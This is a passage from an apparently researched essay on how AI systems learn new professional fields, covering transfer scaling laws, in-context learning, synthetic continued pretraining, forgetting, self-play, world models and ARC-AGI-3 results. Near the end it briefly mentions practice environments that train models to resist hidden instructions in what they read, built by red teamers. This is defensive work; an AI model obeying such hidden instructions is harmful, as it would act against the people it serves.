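The saving shrinks as the model gets more data from the new field. With 3 million characters of Python, the same formula gives a factor of 72. Bigger models transfer more, and a tenfold increase in parameters is worth roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in Python data. Earlier training on related material also helps more. When half the earlier training data was code in other programming languages, the formula's constants were different, and the factor for 300,000 characters of Python was about 1,800. This is about four times the factor for English alone, a surprisingly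 modest gain.

When Python data was plentiful, earlier training could even do harm. Small models that had started with English never caught up with models trained only on Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and compared it to an athlete having to unlearn bad habits. They noted that larger models might behave differently, and they did not test reinforcement learning or any target other than Python.

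*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which leads to a different forecast for fields that take a lot of data:

L = E + (G + A/P^c) / F^d

L is again the loss, and E is the part of it that no training can remove. P is the amount of pretraining (plus one, so that the formula still works with no pretraining), F is the amount of data from the new field, and the other letters are constants. With unlimited pretraining, A/P^c falls to zero but G remains. Only data from the new field can reduce the loss that G represents, so G measures the distance between the two fields.

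To find the most that pretraining can save, compare a model that has unlimited pretraining with one that has none. They reach the same loss when the second has this many times as much data from the new field:

((G + A)/G)^(1/d)

If A and G were equal and d were 0.3, for instance, the factor would be 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. The factor does not depend on F, so it stays the same however much data the field requires. Under the 2021 formula, the reduction shrinks as the data accumulates. For a profession that takes millions of hours of records to learn, earlier learning would reduce the data needed by a constant factor in the first case and might hardly reduce it at all in the second. Nobody has fitted either formula to a profession.

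### Practice on mathematics and code

AI companies can generate nearly unlimited math and programming problems with checkable answers. If reinforcement learning on these problems also improved a model's legal work, the company training it would need fewer lawyers to supply examples.

In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, in two ways. Fine-tuning it on written solutions often damaged its other abilities, while reinforcement learning mostly improved them. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less, which may be why it did less damage.

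Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues tested six subjects the same year, using 92,000 problems. Mathematics, programming and science improved easily when the model practised on other subjects, but logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed direct practice. The first three are more common in pretraining data than the others, so practice in other subjects seems to help a model use what it learned in pretraining more than it fills gaps in that knowledge.

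The type of practice matters too. Andrew Zhao and colleagues had models invent their own programming exercises, which included predicting a program's output and working out a program from examples of what it does. The two main models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests. Models that other researchers had trained on ordinary programming problems gained only 0.65 points on average. Working out a hidden rule from examples is probably closer to mathematics than writing software to a specification. If so, this is another case of identical elements.

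None of these studies tested anything like a negotiation. The skills they found to transfer were mostly working habits, such as trying several approaches and checking each step. Such habits would help a model notice that two clauses of a contract conflict, but not work out which one the client is willing to give up.

### Practice on patterns without a subject

A way of working should be able to transfer even when it is learned from material with no facts in it. Lee, Han and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), using cellular automata on grids of 144 cells, each in one of ten states. A tiny neural network with random parameters sets the rule for how the cells change at each step. Every grid has its own rule, so a model can only predict the next step by working out the rule from the previous steps.

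Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before any ordinary text. The models then learned web text, mathematics and code up to 1.6 times faster, and ended up 4 to 6% better on a standard measure of prediction. In the largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters needed about 61 billion tokens of web text to match a model trained on 98 billion without the patterns first. Starting with the patterns also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Gains in problem solving were smaller. The share of school mathematics questions a model could solve within 32 attempts each rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

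They then reset one part of the network at a time and found that the benefit came mainly from the attention layers, which determine what earlier material the network uses when it predicts the next token. After training on the patterns, models had 22 times as many attention components that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token, a first step towards copying what came next. Other layers, which seem to store more of the facts, did not help, and models did slightly better on web text when those layers were reset.

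The size of the benefit is disputed. Stern and colleagues made it vanish by using different random starting values, but Lee and colleagues had also tried a different way of setting those values, and in their test the patterns still came out ahead. If Stern and colleagues are right, most of the advantage was never transfer. If the effect is real, it is a kind of far transfer that Gobet and Sala failed to find in people. Adults may gain little from such exercises, though, because they learned to look for patterns as small children.

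### A model that already holds many fields

Human researchers specialise as their fields grow, but a leading language model is trained on textbooks from nearly every field. Its training in one field may already include the idea needed to solve a problem in another.

A model that has learned many fields can still fail to notice that an idea from one applies to a problem in another, as most of Gick and Holyoak's participants did without a hint. But it is easy to give a model many hints. Five hundred fields make 124,750 pairs, and a company could have a copy of the model consider a problem from the point of view of each pair. Most of the suggestions would be worthless. That matters little in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but more in law, where a lawyer would have to read every memo.

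Patel discussed this with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. Sanderson found it bizarre that models could know so many fields and so rarely connect them, but he thought this was starting to change. One of his examples of a connection is a conversation between the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Montgomery had found a formula for the spacing of the numbers that the Riemann hypothesis is about, and Dyson recognised it from the physics of atomic nuclei. A model that knows both subjects wouldn't need two experts to meet to make the connection.

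In 2026 an OpenAI model made a connection of this sort, in a result that Patel mentions. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n dots on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if the unit is a distance that occurs in several directions. If the unit is five steps of the grid, for example, a dot has four neighbours at that distance along the rows and columns, and eight more at three steps one way and four the other, which gives about 6n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the best grids. The model disproved this by replacing the grid with points built from richer number systems. These come from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that few people working on such geometric problems use.

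The geometry and the number theory were both already in print, so the model found a connection between two fields it had read about. This still matters for the argument about domain knowledge, because a connection can sometimes replace new data. If a chip factory has a valve problem that the dairy industry solved and wrote up decades ago, a model could suggest the solution without any trial and error at the factory, once somebody had described the problem to it.

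Sanderson distinguishes such connections from proofs that need a new body of theory. Mathematicians had to build two large theories before anyone could connect them to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both can be right, but neither addresses existing fields that are missing from the training data, as much of contract negotiation and chip manufacturing is.

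The closest thing to a test of that case is a small check by Hernandez and colleagues. Their larger models, trained only on English text, predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on 72 million characters of it. The English text might have contained some Python, so the researchers mixed in another 72 million characters of Python. If stray code fully explained the models' ability, the equivalent amount of Python training should have doubled. It rose to about 320 million characters, 4.5 times the original, and they concluded that most of the original ability had transferred from English.

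The same figures give a rough idea of how much a model gains from its first sample of a field nearly absent from its earlier training. The 72 million characters of real Python added about as much as 250 million would have given an untrained model, so training on English first had made each character about three and a half times as useful. The Python sample was only 0.3% the size of the English text, but it added more than three times as much as the English had by itself. If factories are similar, a model that knows chemistry and engineering will learn more from each maintenance log than an untrained one would, and it could learn more about the factory from even a few logs than from all its earlier training.

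## Learning a field by reading

If a chip factory agrees to share its manuals and maintenance logs, a developer can either put the text in a language model's input and rely on in-context learning, or continue training the model on the text, which changes its parameters. Putting the text in the input takes minutes, but the model retains nothing after the session ends. Training has lasting effects, but a model trained on one copy of a manual can answer surprisingly few questions about it.

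### What happens when a model reads its input

For every input token, each attention layer computes and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model predicts the next token, each layer compares the current position with the stored keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. A rule on page 40 of a manual therefore affects an answer only if the network attends to it when the rule is needed.

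In the standard design, doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of comparisons needed to read it. Developers can save the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to reread the manual for every question, but this takes a lot of memory. Many leading models also accept only about a million tokens at once, while the 50 textbooks used earlier to represent a profession's reading contain about 27 million. The model would have to work from excerpts, and something would have to choose the right ones.

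### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to test whether models could learn a language from their input. They gave the models passages from a 500-page grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a correct one. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. A year later, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole grammar in its input, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

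A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. They used a slightly different score that also accounts for word order.

| Material in the input | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
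|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of the benefit. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book's advantage over the examples alone shrank from 3.6 points to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word glosses. They could also predict the scores quite well from the share of the test's words that appeared in the input, which suggests that the model was mostly using the book as a dictionary.

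Grammar was more useful for other tasks. When Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a standardised list of the language's features, such as its usual word order, the model was up to 8 percentage points better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones than with the whole book, and up to 3 points better than with the examples alone. The book was also hard to learn from, since its author wrote it for linguists. Still, much of a law textbook explains rules, and a model that learns only from the worked examples would miss most of it.

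### New knowledge in the prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of material. Experts wrote or collected 500 texts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the laws and past cases of an invented country, the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones, and tables of experimental data. The texts average about 10,000 tokens, and experts spent about 20 hours on each text and its questions. To pass any of the 1,899 tasks, an answer has to meet every requirement on a checklist, which has 16.6 items on average.

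Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. It solved less than 1% without the texts, so nearly all of its success came from reading them. Scores fell as the texts got longer. Models solved only 11.8% of the tasks that required working out a rule from data or reasoning about a simulated environment.

Models did much better at legal tasks that required finding and applying written regulations than at advising a client, which required weighing evidence and deciding which principles mattered. All ten models solved more than 29% of the regulation tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but one model scored more than 25 points lower on client advice. A model that has just read a country's contract law may be able to find the right clause long before it can give good advice.

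The strict scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements while solving 22.6% of the tasks, and described most failures as near misses. That description seems too generous, because only 281 of roughly 1,470 failed answers missed a single requirement, and the averages imply that a failed answer missed more than a third of its requirements.

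In those 281 cases, the missing item was usually a local rule rather than a fact. For example, a manual might require a log to contain an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is skipped, and the model would report the missing number without the phrase. Yet when Zhong and colleagues had the model list such rules before answering, its lists included 94.4% of the rules on the checklists. They then had it write an answer from the list, look for violations and fix them, which raised the share of solved tasks to 28.1%. Since the lists were nearly complete and most tasks still failed, the model seems to have more trouble applying what it has read than finding it.

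Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Don't Memorize*, took this further by having models turn each text into a structured list of rules and write small programs to check answers against it. This raised the score of Kimi K2.5, an open model, from 15.4% to 21.4%, but used nearly three times as many tokens. All four models they tested did worse on the tasks based on data and simulation, since a list of stated rules is little help when the text doesn't state the rule.

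### Keeping notes when the context runs out

The full record of a long job doesn't fit in a model's input, so software usually replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. The model loses any detail missing from the summary unless it has saved that detail in a file.

The research group Epoch AI tests how well models cope with this by having them play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game with 21 objectives. A model gets the rulebook, a way to look up cards, and ten playthroughs, of which only the last two count. Compaction happens several times per playthrough, so the model can reliably carry specific lessons forward only in its notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the leading models of the time did not improve at all. Even a strategy guide by an experienced player helped them complete only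 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more.

That changed within months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Nobody retrained the models on the game, so the gains show that a model can learn an unfamiliar activity over many sessions without any change to its parameters. GPT-6 Astra now scores higher on average than the median human participant. An outside audit in July had found agents filling their notes with anecdotes and leaving contradictions uncorrected, but Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes.

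Notes still lose some information. On a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196 with plain in-context learning and 0.132 with a notepad, probably because short notes leave out details that matter later. DonanımHaber's *Çinli teknoloji devinden çapıcı yapay zeka tespiti* reports that Tencent, whose researchers helped build CL-bench, sees the big open question as how to make knowledge from the context permanent, including skills and experience as well as facts.

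### Why training on one text teaches little

The most direct way to make what a model reads permanent is to train it on the text, but next-token prediction rewards continuing the text in the order it was written, which is a narrower skill than answering questions about it. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete the sentence, but when asked who composed Abyssal Melodies, they did no better than chance. A model can answer that question easily when the sentence is in its input.

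Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar problem in experiments with invented biographies. A model trained on one biography per person could learn the text perfectly and still answer only about 10% of questions about people who were not in its question-answering training. A model trained on several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, answered more than 95%. Repeating the same wording did not have this effect.

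Models understand common ideas so well because they have read about them in many forms. Forethought points out that models know the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways, and would have learned far less from the original paper alone. A factory's maintenance manual comes with no such explanations and examples, so somebody has to write them.

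### Synthetic continued pretraining

In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues at Stanford turned this idea into an algorithm, which they called synthetic continued pretraining. It uses one language model to write about a small collection of documents, then trains a second model on what the first one wrote.

1. The writing model reads a document and lists its entities, which are the people, places, objects and ideas that matter in it.
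2. It takes two or three entities at a time and, with the document in its input, writes a new text about how they are related.
3. It repeats this for many combinations and for every document in the collection.
4. The developer continues pretraining the second model on the new texts, mixed with some ordinary web text.

A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so even a short one can be turned into a lot of text. For a chip factory, the texts might relate a valve to the gas it controls, then the valve to an alarm, then all three to a fault recorded in the log. The texts spell out connections that a reader would otherwise have to work out, and give the model many ways to reach each fact, but they add no facts to the original documents.

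Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 455 million tokens of text based on 265 stories and articles, 350 times the 1.3 million tokens in the originals. They trained Llama 3 8B on the new text, then gave it multiple-choice questions about the original documents, which it could not see while answering.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.5% |
| The original documents | 38.2% |
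| Paraphrases of the documents | 43.1% |
| Texts relating the entities | 56.2% |

Training on the original documents made the model slightly worse. Paraphrases helped a little, but texts about relationships helped much more, and the score was still rising with the logarithm of the amount of text when the experiment ended. The untrained model got 60.4% when a search program put relevant passages in its input, so training gave the model about 80% of the benefit of having the documents available. Combining training with search gave 62.6%, which suggests that their benefits overlap but neither method fully replaces the other.

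At the same ratio, a profession's 50 textbooks would become about 9 billion tokens, or about 1/2,400 of the 22 trillion tokens used to train the largest K2-Horizon models. A company with enough chips could generate this text and train on it within days. So for knowledge already in print, the poor sample efficiency of today's training increases the computing power needed but adds very little calendar time.

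This result may not carry over to a profession. The questions tested whether the model understood stories and articles, which takes less skill than drafting a contract. The model that wrote the study material was also much stronger than the one that learned from it. A frontier system would have no stronger model to rely on, so it would have to write its own study material. If a model misunderstands a passage in a manual, it may write hundreds of texts that repeat the mistake.

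### Models that write their own study material

Two projects from 2025 suggest that it could. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and a different group of colleagues searched an ordinary pretraining collection for pairs of documents on related subjects. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair after reading the first, and used it to generate many new documents. They then trained a new model on the original and generated documents together.

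One experiment trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on synthetic documents generated from an existing collection of text. Two comparison models at each size used the same amount of computation. One reread the original collection many times, and the other trained on a collection with 20 times as much unique text. Training on the synthetic documents closed up to about 60% of the performance gap between these two. No stronger model was involved, so all of the gain came from relationships already present in the original collection. Some of the remaining 40% presumably comes from facts that appear only in the larger collection, which rewriting the original could not recover.

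SEAL, a method from Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, aims to teach a model the contents of a specific passage rather than improve its general ability. The model reads the passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and trains on those notes. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of notes that lead to good scores.

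The 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of the questions before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding its own notes to the training raised the score to 39.7%, and the notes it wrote after two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%. Notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. So a small model can learn to write notes that are about as useful for its own training as a stronger model's notes.

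The method is slow because judging one set of notes means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds even for a short passage. It also needs questions with known answers while the model is learning to take notes. As the model learned one passage after another, it did worse on the earlier ones.

### Forgetting

A network uses the same parameters for every field it learns. When a developer trains it on maintenance logs, each adjustment makes the next token of a log more probable, with no protection for what the network learned about contract law. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and it quickly lost that ability when they taught it to add two.

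The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old material with the new. Yang and colleagues did this by including about one token of general web text for every nine of their own. Replay works well for a company that has kept its training data, but it adds computation, and a small sample of old text can't protect everything a model knows. The company can also wait and include the new field in its next full pretraining run, though that may take months.

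Continual learning research studies how a model can keep learning new things without losing old ones. Much recent work tries to make each update smaller or more selective. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues used a network with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. They updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned a set of trivia facts this way, its score on other general questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they updated all the parameters, and by 71% when they used a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. The model learned the new facts about equally well in each case.

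The source of the training examples also affects how much a model forgets. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that the more an update changes a model's answers on the new task, the more the model forgets about other tasks. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than copying an expert's answers, because the model trains on answers it already had some chance of giving. This fits the finding by Huan and colleagues that reinforcement learning on mathematics did less harm to other abilities.

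Many of the researchers behind that study used the idea in a method they published in early 2026. One copy of the model is given an expert's demonstration in its input. A second copy attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its predictions towards the first copy's. In effect, this turns what the model can learn in context into a lasting change, in steps that stay close to its existing behaviour. A single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method depends on good in-context learning, so it works better in larger models.

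These are large improvements, but the tests involved a few skills or a modest number of facts. To add hundreds of professions one after another, a company would need the losses to stay small over a far longer sequence, and nobody has published a test on that scale.

Another option is to leave the model's parameters unchanged. In 2025 Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a small file of keys and values to stand in for a long document, using practice conversations the model generated about the document. The model loads the file as if it had just read the text. This matched ordinary in-context learning while using 38.6 times less memory, and it let a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens use 484,000 tokens of Kalamang material. Training the file just to predict the document worked much worse. Because the parameters never change, removing the file restores the old model exactly.

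### One reader and many copies

Once a model has learned the 50 textbooks through training, the company can give every copy the updated parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer in about seven minutes. The company pays for the training once, however many copies use it, so it can afford to spend far more on studying each book than a law firm could spend on one trainee.

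Combining what different copies have learned is harder. If one copy studies contract law and another studies chip manufacturing, their parameters change in different ways, and adding the two sets of changes can damage what each copy learned. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tried this with models that classify images. Combining two specialists into one model kept about 99% of their accuracy on average, but combining eight kept about 91%. A company that still has the study texts can avoid the loss by training one model on all of them.

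Notes are easier to share than changes to parameters, because any model that can read them can use them, including a later model with a completely different design. Changes to parameters don't carry over this way, so when an AI system designs a new kind of network, that network has to learn every field again from text. At 9 billion tokens for each of 500 fields, this takes about 4.5 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of a 22-trillion-token pretraining run. Every new design would need this training again, but the developer would already have the texts and would not have to ask the factory for its logs again.

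## Learning a field by practice and experiment

Some things are missing from written records, and an AI can learn them only by trying them or from a person who already knows. A maintenance log doesn't record what would have happened if the engineer had opened a different valve, and a signed contract doesn't show what else the other side would have accepted. How long this learning takes depends on where the answer comes from. A computer can work out the result of a chess move almost instantly, while an advanced chip can take three months to pass through a factory.

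### Practice when a computer can run the rules

DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and random play, and improved by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

1. The network takes in a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of the final result.
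2. Before each move, the program tries out 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly. It tends to play the moves it tried most often.
3. At the end of the game, the program applies the rules to see who won.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the choices made in the search, and its estimate closer to the actual result.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would find alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate.

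| Game | Practice games | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that all earlier strong programs for chess and shogi had used rules of thumb specific to the game. AlphaZero came up with the most popular human openings by itself, without such rules.

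AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero could play so quickly because it needed nothing from outside except the rules. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to play the games and only 64 newer ones to adjust the network, and they could have added more chips to get more experience.

The same is true of mathematical proofs, much of programming and the parts of chip design that engineers can test in a circuit simulator. Negotiation is different because two copies of a model that bargain with each other millions of times learn what the other copy will accept, which may not be what a client will accept. When Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two negotiating programs against each other in 2017, the programs' language drifted away from normal English.

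### Practice inside a learned simulator

When nobody can write down the rules, a system may be able to learn them from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tried this with Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make them into tools. Their system, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds without practising in the game. It learned from recordings of people playing, including their mouse movements and key presses. The recordings totalled 2,541 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work.

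Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next frame of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. This gave it a simulator, or world model, that could generate the results of actions nobody had recorded. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when an action would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside the simulator, where training made successful actions more likely.

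Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in the real game for an hour at a time. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A model pretrained on text and images that learned the game only by imitating the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the simulator seems to have helped a lot, although experienced people take only about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

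The simulator's main weakness is its memory, which covers only the last 9.6 seconds. A search for diamonds lasts more than 100 times as long. People who played inside the simulator could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall, but the items they were carrying sometimes changed for no reason.

An earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings, by practising in the game itself for up to 100 million steps (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). An AI could not do that much trial and error in a chip factory, so learning from recordings would be much more useful there.

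Dreamer 4 also needed surprisingly few records of what the players did. With key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its simulator predicted the effects of actions 85% or 100% as well as it did with key presses for all of them, depending on the measure. A factory might therefore be able to train a simulator on a lot of ordinary video, with detailed control records for only a small part of it. But if nobody has ever opened a certain valve during a certain reaction, the video can't show what would happen. The simulator's prediction would be a guess, and a system that practised in the simulator might learn to rely on a wrong one.

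*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a learned simulator to reduce real practice. The program plays a little, learns to predict how its actions change the game, and uses those predictions to search ahead much as AlphaZero does. As it improves, it revisits its old experience and works out what it should have done. With 50,000 to 200,000 real actions per task, it beat the 2023 version of Dreamer on 50 of 66 tasks.

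*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports the scores of an AI system that had 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, to learn each game in a set of Atari video games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score, its average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. A few very high scores raised the average, but the system also beat the tester on more than half the games. The comparison is fairer than most because the tester had also practised each game for about two hours.

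The program still did badly at some long games with rare rewards. The classic examples are Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, where a player may have to take many correct steps before scoring anything. Without people's prior knowledge, a program has to find the whole sequence largely by chance, and a simulator doesn't help much until the program has found a reward. Another DeepMind program, Agent57, gave itself rewards for reaching new situations and so beat the human score on all 57 games in a standard set, but it needed far more than two hours of play.

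### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this definition, AlphaZero is highly skilled but not very intelligent. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough practice or training data.

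Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that a system shouldn't have met before. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the puzzles are small games without instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that it counts every action a system takes the first time it plays. The basic score for a level is:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

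ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on games and scores them by how many actions they need compared with a good first-time human player. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Scores then rose very quickly.

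| Month in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at launch | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 100% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figure is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In December, a team called Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems with 72.56%.

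Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates how much GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score depended on its harness, the software that runs the model. The harness gave the model no hints about the games. It preserved the model's reasoning between moves and shortened long records, whereas the standard harness kept only the notes the model chose to write. The difference suggests that the model had learned the games but couldn't record everything useful in its notes. By contrast, with a harness that people had built for one game, an earlier model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

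According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, so that figure may not be exact. Even so, it is good evidence that AI doesn't always need far more experience than a person to learn something new.

Faster learning may not explain the whole rise. Some of the early difficulty was probably visual. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 29 steps per level on five similar games in text form, while people needed 47. Developers may also have trained newer models on puzzles of this type. In a private test of similar games, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse than the older model when one of the games combined rules in a less familiar way.

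These games are also small and complete, with an immediate response to every action. A physical job is harder to pick up from a few attempts, even in a simulator. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot after five practice runs per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and all nine models got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse. But none put any laundry in the washing machine, mainly because they were bad at grasping things.

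### Knowledge that passes from person to person

Even trained scientists find some skills hard to learn from instructions. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. The design was already in print, but Collins found that every team that succeeded had been in touch with people who had built a working laser.

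The wire between an electrode and a capacitor had to be short, but early builders of the laser didn't know this mattered. Anyone who copied a working laser made the wire short without thinking about it, while someone working from a circuit diagram could easily make it too long. A video of a working laser would have shown the short wire even though its builders couldn't have explained it. So recording people at work can capture some of their tacit knowledge.

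Other tacit knowledge is harder to record. Collins later studied measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. A Russian group had published excellent results, but Western groups could not match them for about 20 years, until scientists from Glasgow worked alongside the Russians. Part of the skill was knowing how to hang the crystal from a thread, including how much to grease the thread, and a camera would not easily have captured that.

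### Buying experience from experts

AI companies already buy some of this knowledge as step-by-step records of experts' work. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Scale AI once relied on crowds of ordinary workers to label data, but now recruits more people with professional qualifications.

Companies also buy practice environments. One for contract law might contain an email inbox, a draft agreement, a client played by another model and a checklist for scoring the result. A model can attempt a task thousands of times in an environment, whereas a recording shows only one way to do it. The environment's builders still need a specialist to choose realistic cases and decide what counts as a good answer. The company Mechanize avoids part of this work by building environments from existing software and using the original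 program as the standard for comparison.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. They spend tens of billions on computing, so they could afford much more data if enough experts were available. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist hidden instructions in the material they read, and building such environments takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that building environments too fast produces poor ones.

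More money can attract people from other jobs, but it can't quickly create a specialist who needs ten years of training. The shortage of specialists should be worst in small fields and at the highest levels of skill. It should matter less for ordinary contract work, which many thousands of lawyers already do.

### Waiting for an experiment

An AI can't learn from specialists what nobody knows yet. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists five factors that can limit progress no matter how intelligent an AI is.

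- Cells, animals, machines and people work at their own speed, and some experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- A field may lack data. Particle physicists, for instance, can only analyse what their accelerators produce.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very good theory can't predict them far ahead.
- People have laws, habits and institutions that slow things down, such as the rules for clinical trials.
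- Physical laws set some limits that nobody can get around, including the speed of light.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example with better experiments. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speed-up would be a huge change, but it is tiny compared with that of AlphaZero, which fitted 5,000 years of play into nine hours.

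Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which ones work. A reliable early sign of ageing, such as one measured by a blood test, could shorten the wait. But researchers would first have to show that the sign predicts how long people live, and they could do that faster with stored blood samples from people whose later health is on record.

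An AI can also save time by needing fewer experiments. Suppose a chip manufacturer adjusts its process after each three-month batch. If it takes 20 batches to get the settings right, the work takes five years. A better learner that needs only five batches would finish in 15 months. It could also test many settings in each batch by varying them across wafers.

### A thousand people for four months

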